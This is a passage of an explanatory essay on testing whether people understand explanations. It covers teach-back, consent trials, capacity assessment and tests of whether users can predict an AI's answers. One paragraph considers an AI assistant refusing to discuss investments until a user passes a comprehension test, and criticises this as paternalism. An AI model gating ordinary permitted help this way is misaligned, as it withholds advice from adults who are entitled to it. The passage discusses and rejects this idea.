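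It then asks Daniel to describe how he will use the inhalers, so it can check whether it explained them clearly. He writes: "Got it. The brown one treats the underlying inflammation and the blue one gives quick relief. So when I have a bad spell I'll use the blue for the wheezing and take the brown morning and evening until things settle. If I'm getting through a lot of the blue, I'll book an appointment."

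| Point on the list | What Daniel said | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Use the brown inhaler twice a day, even when well | Morning and evening "until things settle" | Wrong |
| The brown inhaler works slowly, and its benefit wears off | Only that it treats inflammation | Missing |
| Use the blue inhaler for wheezing, because it works quickly | Blue for wheezing and "quick relief" | Right |
| See a doctor or nurse if you need the blue inhaler three or more times a week | An appointment if he uses "a lot" | Partly right |

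Daniel plans to stop the brown inhaler whenever he feels better, which was the most important mistake for the explanation to prevent. Someone marking his reply on general impression would probably have passed him, because he sounds as if he has understood and even supplies "inflammation", a word the assistant did not use.

The assistant now gives a different explanation of the points Daniel got wrong. It tells him that the brown inhaler prevents bad spells but does little to end one, so if he stops using it when he feels well, he loses the protection that is keeping him well. It adds that "a lot" means three or more times a week. Daniel tries again: "I take the brown one twice a day even when I'm fine, because it builds up slowly and wears off if I stop. The blue one is for wheezing because it works fast, and if I need it three times in a week I'll see the nurse."

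The user now has all four points right, but the record should still show that he got only one fully right at first. If many users make the same mistake, the developer needs to rewrite the original explanation, and couldn't tell that from the final scores alone.

### How a quiz with feedback differs

In a quiz with feedback, the explainer asks every user the same questions and corrects the wrong answers. This makes scores easy to compare, and the questions can cover points a user might not think to mention. But a quiz reveals only the mistakes its writer anticipated. A question about how often to use the brown inhaler, with "twice a day" among the options, would have missed Daniel's plan to stop. Teach-back can uncover mistakes like his, but someone has to judge what the user meant, and markers may disagree.

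Researchers use the terms inconsistently. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, another trial protocol, describes "teach-back" consent in which staff check understanding with four comprehension questions. Sudore's best-known study is also closer to a repeated quiz than a teach-back.

That study, *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006), involved 204 people aged 50 or over who were deciding whether to join a trial of clearer forms for recording wishes about future medical care. Of these, 40% had limited literacy. Staff read them a consent form written at the level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old, asked seven true-or-false questions, explained again what they had missed, and repeated the process. Only 28% answered every question correctly the first time, but 80% had done so after the second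 round, and 98% of those who took part in the process eventually did. People with lower literacy needed more rounds, as did Black participants, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

In the first round, 72% of people made at least one mistake after hearing a simple form read aloud, which is a strong warning against relying on plain language alone. The 98% is harder to interpret because every participant went through the same process. The study therefore cannot show whether repeated questioning worked better than an alternative such as spending the same time on a longer discussion.

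### What the controlled trials found

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports a trial of 575 patients awaiting elective surgery at seven American veterans' hospitals. All of them went through the same computer-based consent program, but for a randomly chosen group the program also prompted the clinician to have the patient repeat the key information before signing. Immediately afterwards, patients answered 23 to 26 questions about their operation.

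The repeat-back group scored 71.4% on average and the others 68.2%. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than one extra correct answer per patient. The gain was largest for surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, where the scores were 73.4% and 67.7%. Repeat-back added 2.6 minutes to the consent process, which clinicians found acceptable.

*Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014) reports how the same patients rated the process. In the repeat-back group, 69% strongly agreed that the consent was easy to understand, compared with 67% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings therefore did not reflect the improvement in test scores, although a gain that small would be hard for any patient to notice. Repeating the information back did not seem to irritate people, since 90% strongly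 agreed that they were satisfied, compared with 87% in the other group.

Two systematic reviews appear to disagree about whether this kind of checking works. The one that Seely and colleagues rely on covers 52 studies of consent to medical treatment. Its authors counted significant gains in all three trials of discussion with teach-back or a test and feedback, compared with 6 of 14 written aids. Nishimura and colleagues, who reviewed consent to research, found a significant gain in only one of three trials of tests with feedback. The six trials look less contradictory side by side:

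| Consent to | How researchers checked understanding | People | Score without the check | Score with it | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Patients repeated key points before signing | 575 | 68% | 71% | Yes |
| Spinal surgery | Patients took a test, saw the corrections and spoke to a nurse by phone | 100 | 57% | 80% | Yes |
| Spinal injections | Patients repeated 12 points without error | 99, in three groups | 55% | 74% | Yes |
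| Research | Staff asked questions and immediately gave the answers | 24 | 57% | 68% | No |
| Research | Staff asked questions, waited for a reply and then gave the answers | 32 | 57% | 67% | No |
| Research | Participants retook a quiz up to three times if they made mistakes | 100 | 69% | 89% | Yes |

People who had the check scored higher in every trial. The two "failures" had gains of 10 and 11 points, while the largest "success" had a gain of about 3. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, and 24 or 32 people are too few to distinguish a 10-point gain from luck. The number of significant results therefore partly depends on how many of the trials were large.

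Three successes in three trials is also a small sample. If teach-back and feedback had the same 43% success rate as written aids, all three trials would succeed about 8% of the time. The two reviews also counted different things. Patients were asked to repeat information back in only two of the three treatment trials and in none of the three research trials. The two smallest trials involved people with mental illness, who may have needed a different kind of help.

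The treatment review rated 44% of its 52 studies, including the trial of spinal injections, as having a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or measurement could have distorted the results. In that trial, a third group looked at diagrams of the 12 points without repeating them and scored 73%, about the same as the teach-back group. Most of the benefit of teach-back may therefore have come from going over the information a second time.

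*Teach-back* (2020), a review, is more favourable, finding the method effective in 19 of 20 studies. However, the outcomes ranged from recall to hospital readmissions, and the reviewers rated only four of the studies as high quality and seven as weak. Studies that find no benefit may also be less likely to be published. Based on the trials, checking and correcting probably improves test scores, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

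How long the benefit lasts is also unclear. In the spinal surgery trial, patients who had taken the test and spoken to a nurse still scored 75% after six months, compared with 54% for the others. But Seely and colleagues also cite a study of heart-failure patients in which the effect of teach-back weakened over time after they left hospital. An assistant that teaches someone to use an inhaler should probably check again a few weeks later.

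### Passing by memorising

In a 2004 review of consent research, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel warned that when researchers give people feedback on a test and then ask the same questions again, a higher score may only mean that people have memorised the answers. This concern applies to the trial in which scores rose from 69% to 89%, because participants who made mistakes repeated the quiz.

The answers to true-or-false questions are especially easy to memorise. Someone told that "true" was wrong knows the answer is "false", and can get it right next time without understanding why. Repeated attempts also help people who are guessing, even without correction. On a single true-or-false question, half of them will pass the first time, three quarters by the second attempt and seven eighths by the third. Both problems could have inflated the 98% in Sudore's study, but the 28% who got everything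 right the first time had no earlier round to memorise.

Nishimura and colleagues point out a related weakness. In many studies of tests with feedback, only people who fail the first test take another. Their scores then have little room to fall, and no similar group takes the second test without the extra teaching.

Asking people to use their own words makes memorising harder but doesn't prevent it. Daniel's second restatement closely followed what the assistant had just told him. The assistant should therefore add a held-out question about a situation the explanation didn't cover, such as "You start wheezing on a walk and have only the brown inhaler with you. Will it stop the wheezing?" The correct answer is no, because the brown inhaler takes days or weeks to work. Daniel would need his blue inhaler or medical help.

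Suppose he replies, "Yes, because it treats the inflammation." He has repeated that the brown inhaler builds up slowly without seeing what this means in an emergency. His record would now show that he got one of the four points fully right on the first attempt, all four on the last, and the new question wrong. The assistant should explain again and then ask a different question, because he has already seen the one about the walk. So it needs several prepared questions for each important point.

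When researchers compare teach-back with an ordinary explanation, both groups should spend the same amount of time with the material and answer questions that neither has seen. Otherwise, the teach-back group may do better because of extra practice or time.

### When the explainer is an AI

Chatbots seem well suited to teach-back because they can ask for a restatement at any hour and explain something a third time without delaying a clinic. But they rarely check understanding unless prompted. Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, asked four chatbots for all the information a patient would need to consent to each of six cancer operations. Only one of the 24 answers made any attempt to check understanding. In that answer, ChatGPT offered help with understanding a pathology report.

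The request was for information, and the researchers judged only the first reply, so the study does not show what these chatbots would have done in a longer conversation or if told to check the patient's understanding. It does show that an answer can get high marks without such a check. Surgeons gave Gemini's answers an average of 72.3 out of 80 for quality, including 4.8 out of 5 for supporting shared decision-making. Accuracy needs a separate test, because a patient could perfectly restate an error such as Grok's reference to a "rectal feeding tube" after surgery to remove the oesophagus.

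Trials of AI in real consent discussions have mostly measured other things. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, describe three randomised trials of ChatGPT:

- Before coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, patients who could put questions to ChatGPT understood the risks significantly better than those who had only the usual discussion with a doctor. The two groups were about equally satisfied.
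- Before a vasectomy, clinicians gave patients who had used ChatGPT an average of 8.8 for understanding and the others 6.7. Consultations were about three minutes shorter.
- Before knee replacement, patients who had help from ChatGPT were less anxious and more satisfied with the education they received.

Only the angiography trial provides evidence about what patients understood. The vasectomy scores are clinicians' impressions, and the knee trial's results concern how patients felt. In the angiography trial, a satisfaction survey would again have missed the difference. Dababneh and colleagues do not report that ChatGPT asked patients to restate anything in any of the three trials, so all three tested AI as a source of answers.

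Better evidence that software can ask the questions comes from older, simpler programs. In the review of consent to treatment, all five interactive programs that included questions with feedback improved comprehension. One was a tablet program for 288 people considering a kidney transplant from a donor with a raised risk of infection. It gave extra information after wrong answers and required a correct answer before users could move on. Users scored 67% immediately afterwards, compared with 45% for people who had only the usual education. At a later test, the gap narrowed to 58% against 47%. The program took an average of 47 minutes, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

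A language model could go further and respond to whatever the user says. Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai (2026), in *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, propose a system that would adapt explanations to the patient's reading level, transcribe the patient's spoken restatement, score its meaning, explain again where needed, and go into more detail when a procedure is riskier. Dentists would supervise the system and could overrule it.

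Explaining again in simpler language is probably the easiest part of a teach-back. Dababneh and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT was asked to simplify its answers. The schooling needed to read them fell from about twelve years to seven and a half, and their quality stayed high.

Transcribing and scoring are riskier. Thakkar and colleagues report that speech recognition gets 10% to 15% of words wrong in organised clinical conversations, and they argue that small errors do not matter if the meaning survives. But losing "don't" from "I don't stop when I feel better" would reverse the meaning, so patients should see the transcript before the system scores it. Scoring the overall similarity between a restatement and the explanation would also be dangerous, because Daniel's first attempt was very similar to what the assistant had told him. The proposal includes a safer method, which checks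 for each essential point separately and flags any that are missing, but it would also need to flag contradictions. No trial has tested the complete system, and the support for its parts comes mostly from outside dentistry.

The closest experiment so far tested whether a model could check understanding while explaining a topic. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had people spend up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto from the language model Llama 3.1. Some participants talked to a model instructed only to explain the topic, and others to one instructed to find gaps in their knowledge and adjust its explanations. The 277 people in the analysis rated their own understanding before and after the conversation, and afterwards also took tests of what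 they knew and how well they could apply it.

The instructions led the model to ask more questions about what people already knew and whether they were following, and participants sent an average of 9.3 messages instead of 8.2. The checking questions seemed to improve understanding in some cases, but the model didn't consistently work out what people had understood and adapt to it. It tended to lecture with either set of instructions.

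This was a weaker intervention than a teach-back. The model could move on without getting a correct restatement, and it was instructed not to reveal that it was monitoring the user, whereas in a teach-back users are told this at the start. The study also measured participants' objective understanding only once, to avoid giving them practice, so it cannot show how much each person learned. In a direct trial of AI-run teach-back, the model would check each restatement against a list of points and return to any that were missing. The trial would then compare its users with people who had spent the same time in an ordinary chat, using questions that neither group had seen.

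## Assessing decision-making capacity and what it adds

Daniel could pass a teach-back on his inhalers and still not use them. He might be able to say exactly when to take the brown one, but privately think that he has a lingering cold and that the instructions are for people with asthma. Psychiatrists look for this problem when they assess whether patients can make their own medical decisions, and would say he lacks *appreciation*.

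### Four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the usual framework in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). Legal standards vary but are generally based on four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, and reasoning about the options.

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) opens with the case of a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot. Surgeons want to amputate her lower leg. She refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and does not want to lose part of her body before she dies. Her doctor has noticed that she is increasingly confused and suspects depression. An assessor would ask her questions like these. The last column describes other patients, each of whom has the ability in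 the row above but lacks the one in their own row.

| Ability | Question | A patient who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Have you decided about the operation? | She reverses her answer every few hours. |
| Understanding | What has the surgeon told you, in your own words? | She firmly says no but cannot say what the operation is. |
| Appreciation | What do you believe will happen without it? | She can repeat that the surgeons think she may die, but talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. |
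| Reasoning | What makes refusing better than having it? | She accepts that refusing will probably kill her, and refuses because she wants to see her grandson marry next year. |

The patient who expects her feet to heal comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, which bases her on a published case. Appelbaum's patient may well have all four abilities. Many people would reject her reason for refusing, but it follows from what she values. Assessors are supposed to judge how a patient reached a decision, not whether they would have made the same one.

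### The interviews and their scores

Doctors are unreliable at assessing capacity without a structure. Appelbaum describes a study in which five physicians watched recorded assessments and agreed about who was competent barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46. In a study of 302 medical inpatients, as many as 48% may have lacked capacity, but their clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of them.

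The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research is a structured interview that researchers tailor to their own study. It takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer goes over the key information and asks 21 questions, scoring each answer 2 if adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. Thirteen questions cover understanding (0 to 26 points), three cover appreciation (0 to 6), four cover reasoning (0 to 8), and one covers expressing a choice.

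*Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent* reports that when two people scored the same interview, their agreement was 0.94 for understanding, 0.90 for appreciation and 0.80 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect. When different interviewers saw the same person within two weeks, the figures were 0.77, 0.68 and 0.82, though that comparison included only eight people. Agreement between interviewers was lowest for appreciation, perhaps because that score depends so much on how an interviewer follows up a vague answer.

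The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent is much quicker, with ten questions that take less than five minutes. Each answer earns 0 to 2 points, and the test does have a cutoff, at 14.5 points out of 20. *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (2007) presents the test as a screen for people who need a fuller assessment or more help. Investigators can make the scoring more consistent by writing model answers worth 0, 1 and 2 points before they recruit anyone, as the protocol *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder* requires.

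The San Diego questions were reasonably consistent with one another in the original study. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far people who do well on one item also do well on the others, was 0.77 for 127 outpatients with schizophrenia and 0.76 for 30 healthy people. *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants* (Xu, Fields and colleagues, 2023) reported an alpha of 0.30 for 130 older Texans with cognitive impairment. Nearly everyone got certain items right, which tends to lower alpha. Even so, a total score from such loosely related items is weak evidence of what a particular person has understood.

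Another source of error, the writing of the questions, has not been measured for either instrument. According to the review *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, agreement between scorers is acceptable for most research-consent instruments, but there are no data on whether two people tailoring the same instrument to the same study would write equivalent questions. This gap would matter more for AI, where every explanation needs its own questions.

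### Why the MacArthur tool has no pass mark

The MacArthur scores are meant to inform a judgement that also depends on the risks of the decision and other evidence about the person. The Alzheimer's study shows how much the choice of cutoff affects the result. Researchers interviewed 37 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease about a hypothetical drug trial, and three psychiatrists listened to 18 of the recordings and decided who was capable of consenting. The cutoffs that best matched the psychiatrists' judgements were 18 for understanding, 5 for appreciation and 6 for reasoning. With those cutoffs, 23 of the 37 fell short on at least one ability. When the researchers instead set the cutoffs two standard deviations below the average of a healthy comparison group, 31 fell short, eight more than before. The psychiatrists also differed among themselves, agreeing unanimously on only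 12 of the 16 cases that all three judged.

The researchers warn against applying their cutoffs mechanically elsewhere, because a riskier trial would need a stricter standard. Adding the scores together would be worse, since someone with full marks for understanding and reasoning but none for appreciation would score 34 out of 40, or 85%, while believing that nothing in the explanation applied to her.

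Understanding and appreciation can be almost unrelated. In *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research*, Appelbaum and colleagues (1999) gave the MacArthur interview to 26 women who had joined a psychotherapy trial and found a correlation of 0.03 between their understanding and appreciation scores. Most of the women scored high on both, which would make a correlation hard to detect, but the researchers had found the same pattern in earlier work.

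### The therapeutic misconception

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* describes a 25-year-old college-educated woman who had joined a trial comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She knew that the trial was meant to find out which treatment worked best, described the three groups without prompting, and said that assignment would be random. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea, and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." Asked what "random" meant, she answered correctly, "By lottery, by chance." She then wondered whether the researchers were really using that procedure, and concluded that they were not.

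She would have passed a recall test and probably a teach-back. Her mistake is an example of the therapeutic misconception, in which people confuse research with ordinary care. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three forms. People may believe that researchers will tailor the treatment to their needs, fail to realise that the main purpose of the research is scientific knowledge, or expect an unrealistic personal benefit because they misunderstand the methods.

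Psychiatric News reports figures from two of Appelbaum's studies. In a 1987 survey of 88 people in psychiatric studies, 40% expected their treatment group to reflect their clinical needs, and 50% thought researchers would adjust their dose to suit them. A 2012 study at four academic medical centres used a ten-item scale and found some form of the therapeutic misconception in 50.5% of trial participants. Of these participants overall, 24.5% believed the trial would tailor treatment to the individual, 35% had mistaken beliefs about benefit, and 15% misunderstood its purpose.

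These figures do not show how many people resembled the young woman. In the 1987 survey, 60% did not know that assignment was random, so many of those who expected a treatment chosen for them may never have understood the design. Definitions also differ between studies, and Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, consider this an obstacle to measuring how common the misconception is. To count cases of recall without appreciation, a researcher has to ask the same person both how the trial assigns treatments and how their own treatment will be chosen.

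Even then the answer can be ambiguous. Many of the depressed women lost a point on the question of whether their own needs would determine how often they had therapy. They may have been hoping for individual care, or confused by a safety rule that let staff move anyone who got much worse after random assignment.

Xu and colleagues put the San Diego assessment's question about benefit to older people in Texas. Only 12.3% accepted that the study might not benefit them, although 77.7% correctly identified it as research and not treatment. Even after a second explanation, some insisted that it would benefit them. Expecting to gain something may have been reasonable, since the study offered participants a social programme by telephone and 98.5% knew that they would also be paid. Missing the question about benefit costs two points at most, so someone who got everything else right would still clear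 the cutoff with 18.

Better explanation can reduce the misconception. Christopher and colleagues asked 154 patients to consider a hypothetical trial for their own condition. Before the usual consent presentation, a randomly chosen group watched a 12-minute slideshow on why researchers randomise, limit doses and conceal who gets which treatment. On a scale from 10 to 50, the misconception averaged 30.9 in the control group and about 25 in the slideshow group (the paper's abstract and results give slightly different figures). The control group had no extra material, so some of the difference may have come from the additional time the slideshow group spent thinking about trials.

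Willingness to join was 56% in the ordinary group and 52% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, people willing to join scored 27.9 on the misconception measure, and those unwilling scored 27.8. The researchers could not have judged from people's willingness to join whether they appreciated what joining involved.

### Questions for someone weighing an AI's advice

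Suppose that Ruth asks an AI assistant what to do with £20,000. It replies:

> A global share fund would probably suit you better than a savings account. Over ten years or more, shares have usually grown faster than savings. But they can lose a third of their value in a year, so the fund is suitable only for money you can leave alone for at least five years.

Ruth plans to spend the money on a house deposit next spring, which she has not mentioned. One question for each ability might look like this:

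| Ability | Question | Worth 2 points | Worth 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What did the assistant suggest, and what could go wrong? | "A share fund. It may grow faster, but it could drop by a third." | "A kind of savings account that pays more." |
| Appreciation | What would a bad year for shares mean for your own plans? | "I could lose part of my deposit just before I need it." | "Not much. I'll have taken the money out for the house by then." |
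| Reasoning | Why is the option you prefer better for you than the other? | "I need the money in spring, so I'd rather keep it safe." | "I can't afford to lose any of it, so I want the higher return." |
| Expressing a choice | Have you decided what to do? | "The savings account", "the fund", or "I'm waiting until I've spoken to my sister." | She gives a different answer each time. |

Ruth could get full marks for understanding and none for appreciation. The reasoning question has more than one good answer. If she said she would happily put off buying a house for five years in the hope of a larger deposit, choosing the fund would also earn two points. The last question will seldom tell us much, since only one person in the Alzheimer's study failed it.

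Some clinical trial participants wrongly believe that someone chose their treatment to suit them, and AI users can make a similar mistake. Ruth may know that the assistant gives general information and still assume that it picked the fund to suit her circumstances. As a second appreciation question, researchers could ask her what the assistant knew about her when it suggested the fund. They could ask the woman on warfarin a similar question: "Is there anything about your health that the assistant didn't ask about and that might change its advice?" This mistake may be much more or less common among AI users than among trial participants, so researchers would have to measure it separately.

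Researchers need facts about the user to mark these answers. They could avoid this by asking every participant to advise the same invented character, but the test could then miss errors that come from having a personal stake. The young woman in the drug trial went wrong partly because she hoped her treatment was not left to chance. Someone advising an imaginary Ruth has no deposit to lose and may appreciate the risk better than Ruth does.

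The clinical idea of appreciation also needs changing before it fits AI advice. The minimal interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires patients to believe that the information applies to them, so a patient fails if delusions lead her to reject everything her doctor says. That works when the diagnosis is sound, but an AI's advice may be wrong, and a test that required users to believe it would reward acceptance rather than understanding. Ruth should get full marks for saying, "I don't think this applies to me, because I need the money in spring." The marker should score whether she can connect the advice to her own situation, whatever she then decides.

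Allen and colleagues bring capacity into an AI system more directly. They propose that a language model discuss a medical decision with a patient and then write a report for the doctor, flagging any signs that the patient lacked understanding, was not choosing freely or lacked capacity. The doctor would follow up and obtain the final consent. The paper describes this design without testing it, so it provides no evidence that a model can recognise such signs. Physicians agreed poorly when judging recorded assessments, which is a reason to test this ability carefully. The model would also assess the patient, whereas the questions for Ruth assess what the assistant told her.

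### What happens when the questions grade an explanation

Capacity is specific to a person, a decision and a time. The law in many countries presumes that adults have it, and Appelbaum holds that only people who perform at the very bottom of the range should count as incompetent. If an assessor finds that a patient lacks capacity, a relative or another substitute makes the decision, and may authorise treatment that the patient is refusing. Because the stakes are high, assessors are supposed to help the patient perform as well as possible. They should make sure that someone has explained the information properly, treat causes of confusion such as fever or sedation, and where possible assess the patient twice before concluding that the patient lacks capacity.

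All this help hides how good the original explanation was. A researcher grading an AI's explanation should therefore ask the questions before giving any help, as with the first attempt in a teach-back.

The standard questions may also be too easy for most users. In the Alzheimer's study, 10 of the 15 healthy comparison participants got a perfect score for understanding, and 13 got one for appreciation. Explanations of very different quality could all score near the maximum with such users. The therapeutic misconception shows that capable adults fail harder appreciation questions, so the solution is to write questions about the points where hope or habit is likely to mislead them.

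Researchers have already used capacity instruments to compare ways of explaining. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (Cohen, Byrom and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of electronic and paper consent, two of which used both the MacArthur and the San Diego questions. In the larger of these two, from 2009, outpatients who had a multimedia presentation scored significantly higher on the San Diego assessment than those given paper. On the MacArthur interview, they did significantly better on understanding and expressing a choice, but their gains in appreciation and reasoning were not significant. The study had only 60 people, so this is weak evidence that appreciation is harder to improve. The study does show that the instruments can detect a difference between two presentations, at least among people who find the material difficult.

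### The charge of paternalism

Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, describe how medicine turned against paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good. Once doctors accepted that a patient's own decision should prevail, they needed a way to identify patients who could not make one, and capacity became the test. Asking AI users the same questions could bring paternalism back. If an assistant refused to discuss share funds until Ruth had passed a four-question test, it would be treating an ordinary adult as if her competence were in doubt, even though she could read a magazine and buy a fund tomorrow without any test.

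Someone who favoured such a gate might appeal to the "sliding scale", on which riskier decisions require more capacity. Appelbaum defends it as sound policy and a fair description of what courts do. Its critics reply that a person's abilities do not change with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, and whose skill is the same whether she is cooking breakfast or taking an entrance exam. A stricter standard for riskier decisions seems to be a way of protecting people, even if it is called a test of capacity. Fogal and Schwan would abandon the yes-or-no verdict altogether, because they think it obscures the ethical reasons for or against letting someone decide. An AI developer would be unwise to borrow a verdict so disputed in medicine.

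Using the questions only to evaluate the system avoids most of the objection. Ruth's zero for appreciation then counts against the explanation, which left out the question of when she would need the money, and she remains free to buy the fund. But a company that kept scores under users' names could later use them to turn people away or to answer a complaint, so it should store results by explanation and discard the names. Researchers who discover that Ruth is about to risk her deposit should tell her once they have scored her answers. This gives her a fact and leaves the decision to her, so it is not paternalistic.

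The sliding scale is easier to defend when it applies to explanations, because no user would lose the right to decide. A developer could require a higher pass rate on the appreciation question when the advice concerns users' life savings than when it concerns a phone contract. If too few users passed, the developer would have to improve the assistant.

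## Testing whether a user can predict what the AI will do

Ruth's assistant said that a share fund is suitable only for money she can leave alone for at least five years. She could reasonably expect it to recommend the savings account once she mentions her house deposit. If it still recommended the fund, she would have understood the explanation but predicted the assistant's behavior incorrectly. The tests described so far would miss this, because they check how users interpret an explanation and don't involve asking the AI a second question.

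A prediction test measures *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs after reading its explanation.

### How to run the test

1. Show the participant a question and the AI's answer to it, but hide the explanation.
2. Show a related new question and ask what the AI will answer.
3. Reveal the explanation and ask for the prediction again.
4. Put the new question to the AI and use its reply as the answer key.
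5. Subtract the score without the explanation from the score with it. The difference is the uplift.

The first prediction matters because people can often guess what an AI will say without any explanation, by working out the sensible answer. But answering twice gives people a second chance to think, which could raise their second score. A researcher with enough participants can avoid this by showing the explanation to a randomly chosen half of them.

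Participants asked to predict an AI's answer can easily give their own instead. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) called the AI a "robot" and told participants to guess the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong. Participants who had no idea still had to choose yes or no, but they could report the lowest confidence and write that the choice was a guess.

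The AI may also give different answers to the same question, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against judging an explanation by a single run. A researcher can ask the AI the new question many times and score the user's prediction against the most common reply.

### Choosing the new question

The new question must differ from the original because an explanation can state the answer to the original. Anyone who has read "a global share fund would probably suit you better" can say what the assistant recommended to Ruth. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that earlier studies of written explanations had this flaw. They add that explanations would be of little use if people had to read a new one for every input.

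A question can also be too remote from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise an example from Chen and colleagues' study in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. The reader must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

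### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered no. The explanation was factually correct and easy to follow, but it gave readers the wrong idea of what GPT-4 would do.

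*Simulation precision* measures how often such expectations come true. Let $C$ be the set of new questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation. For each question $x$ in $C$, let $h(x)$ be the reader's prediction and $o(x)$ the model's actual answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=o(x)]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when the prediction matches the answer and 0 otherwise, so precision is the share of correct predictions. The formula leaves out questions the explanation does not settle.

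*Simulation generality* measures how varied the questions in $C$ are:

$$\text{generality} = 1-\frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)}\sum_{x \neq x'}\alpha(x,x')$$

Here $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions, and the formula averages it over every pair. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. Ignoring small words such as "is" and "to", the pork belly question and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of their six distinct words. Their similarity is 0.5, and if they were the only two questions, generality would also be 0.5. An explanation about meat in general would apply to more varied questions and score higher.

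### Ten savers

Suppose ten other people ask Ruth's assistant what to do with £20,000, and each adds one detail. A participant knows that the assistant recommended the fund to Ruth. The participant predicts what it will recommend to each of the ten people, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it. All the answers in this example are invented.

| Detail | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation | Assistant's answer |
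|---|---|---|---|
| 1. House deposit next spring | Savings | Savings | Savings |
| 2. Retirement in 25 years | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| 3. Wedding in two years | Fund ✗ | Savings | Savings |
| 4. New car in four years | Fund | Savings ✗ | Fund |
| 5. University fees for a newborn | Savings ✗ | Fund | Fund |
| 6. Reserve in case of losing a job | Savings | Savings | Savings |
| 7. New roof in three years | Fund ✗ | Savings | Savings |
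| 8. Aged 80, will not touch it for ten years | Savings | Fund ✗ | Savings |
| 9. Already has £100,000 in shares | Fund ✗ | Fund ✗ | Savings |
| 10. Would lose sleep over any loss | Savings | Savings | Savings |

The explanation covers how long the money must stay invested, so the participant can use it to predict the first eight cases. It doesn't mention existing investments or nervousness, so the participant has to guess the last two. Six of the eight predictions made with the explanation are right, which gives a precision of 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

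Over all ten cases, the participant gets six right without the explanation and seven with it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also divide the uplift by the room for improvement, a measure they call normalised simulatability gain. The participant made four mistakes without the explanation and three with it, so the normalised gain is one out of four, or 25%.

The explanation corrected three predictions but made two correct ones wrong, so its 75% precision makes it look more helpful than it was. The assistant did not follow its own five-year rule for the car, and it considered the 80-year-old's age without having said that age mattered. The net gain of one correct prediction could also be luck, since there were only ten questions.

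### The 2023 results and approval

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Language models wrote ten new questions for each explanation, and paid online workers who had passed a qualifying exam predicted how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would answer them, with an average precision of 79.8%. On a second task, the tested models chose which of two replies to an online post people would prefer. GPT-4, rather than people, predicted their choices, and precision averaged 89.0%.

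The measure can detect a bad explanation. When the researchers made models justify the answer the models had not chosen, precision on the yes/no questions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But nobody predicted answers without seeing an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanations helped. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the new questions were about as hard, someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have predicted the models almost as well as the people who used them.

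Other people rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. Each question had four explanations, and the researchers checked whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The correlation was 0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks. The raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters does not seem to explain a correlation so close to zero.

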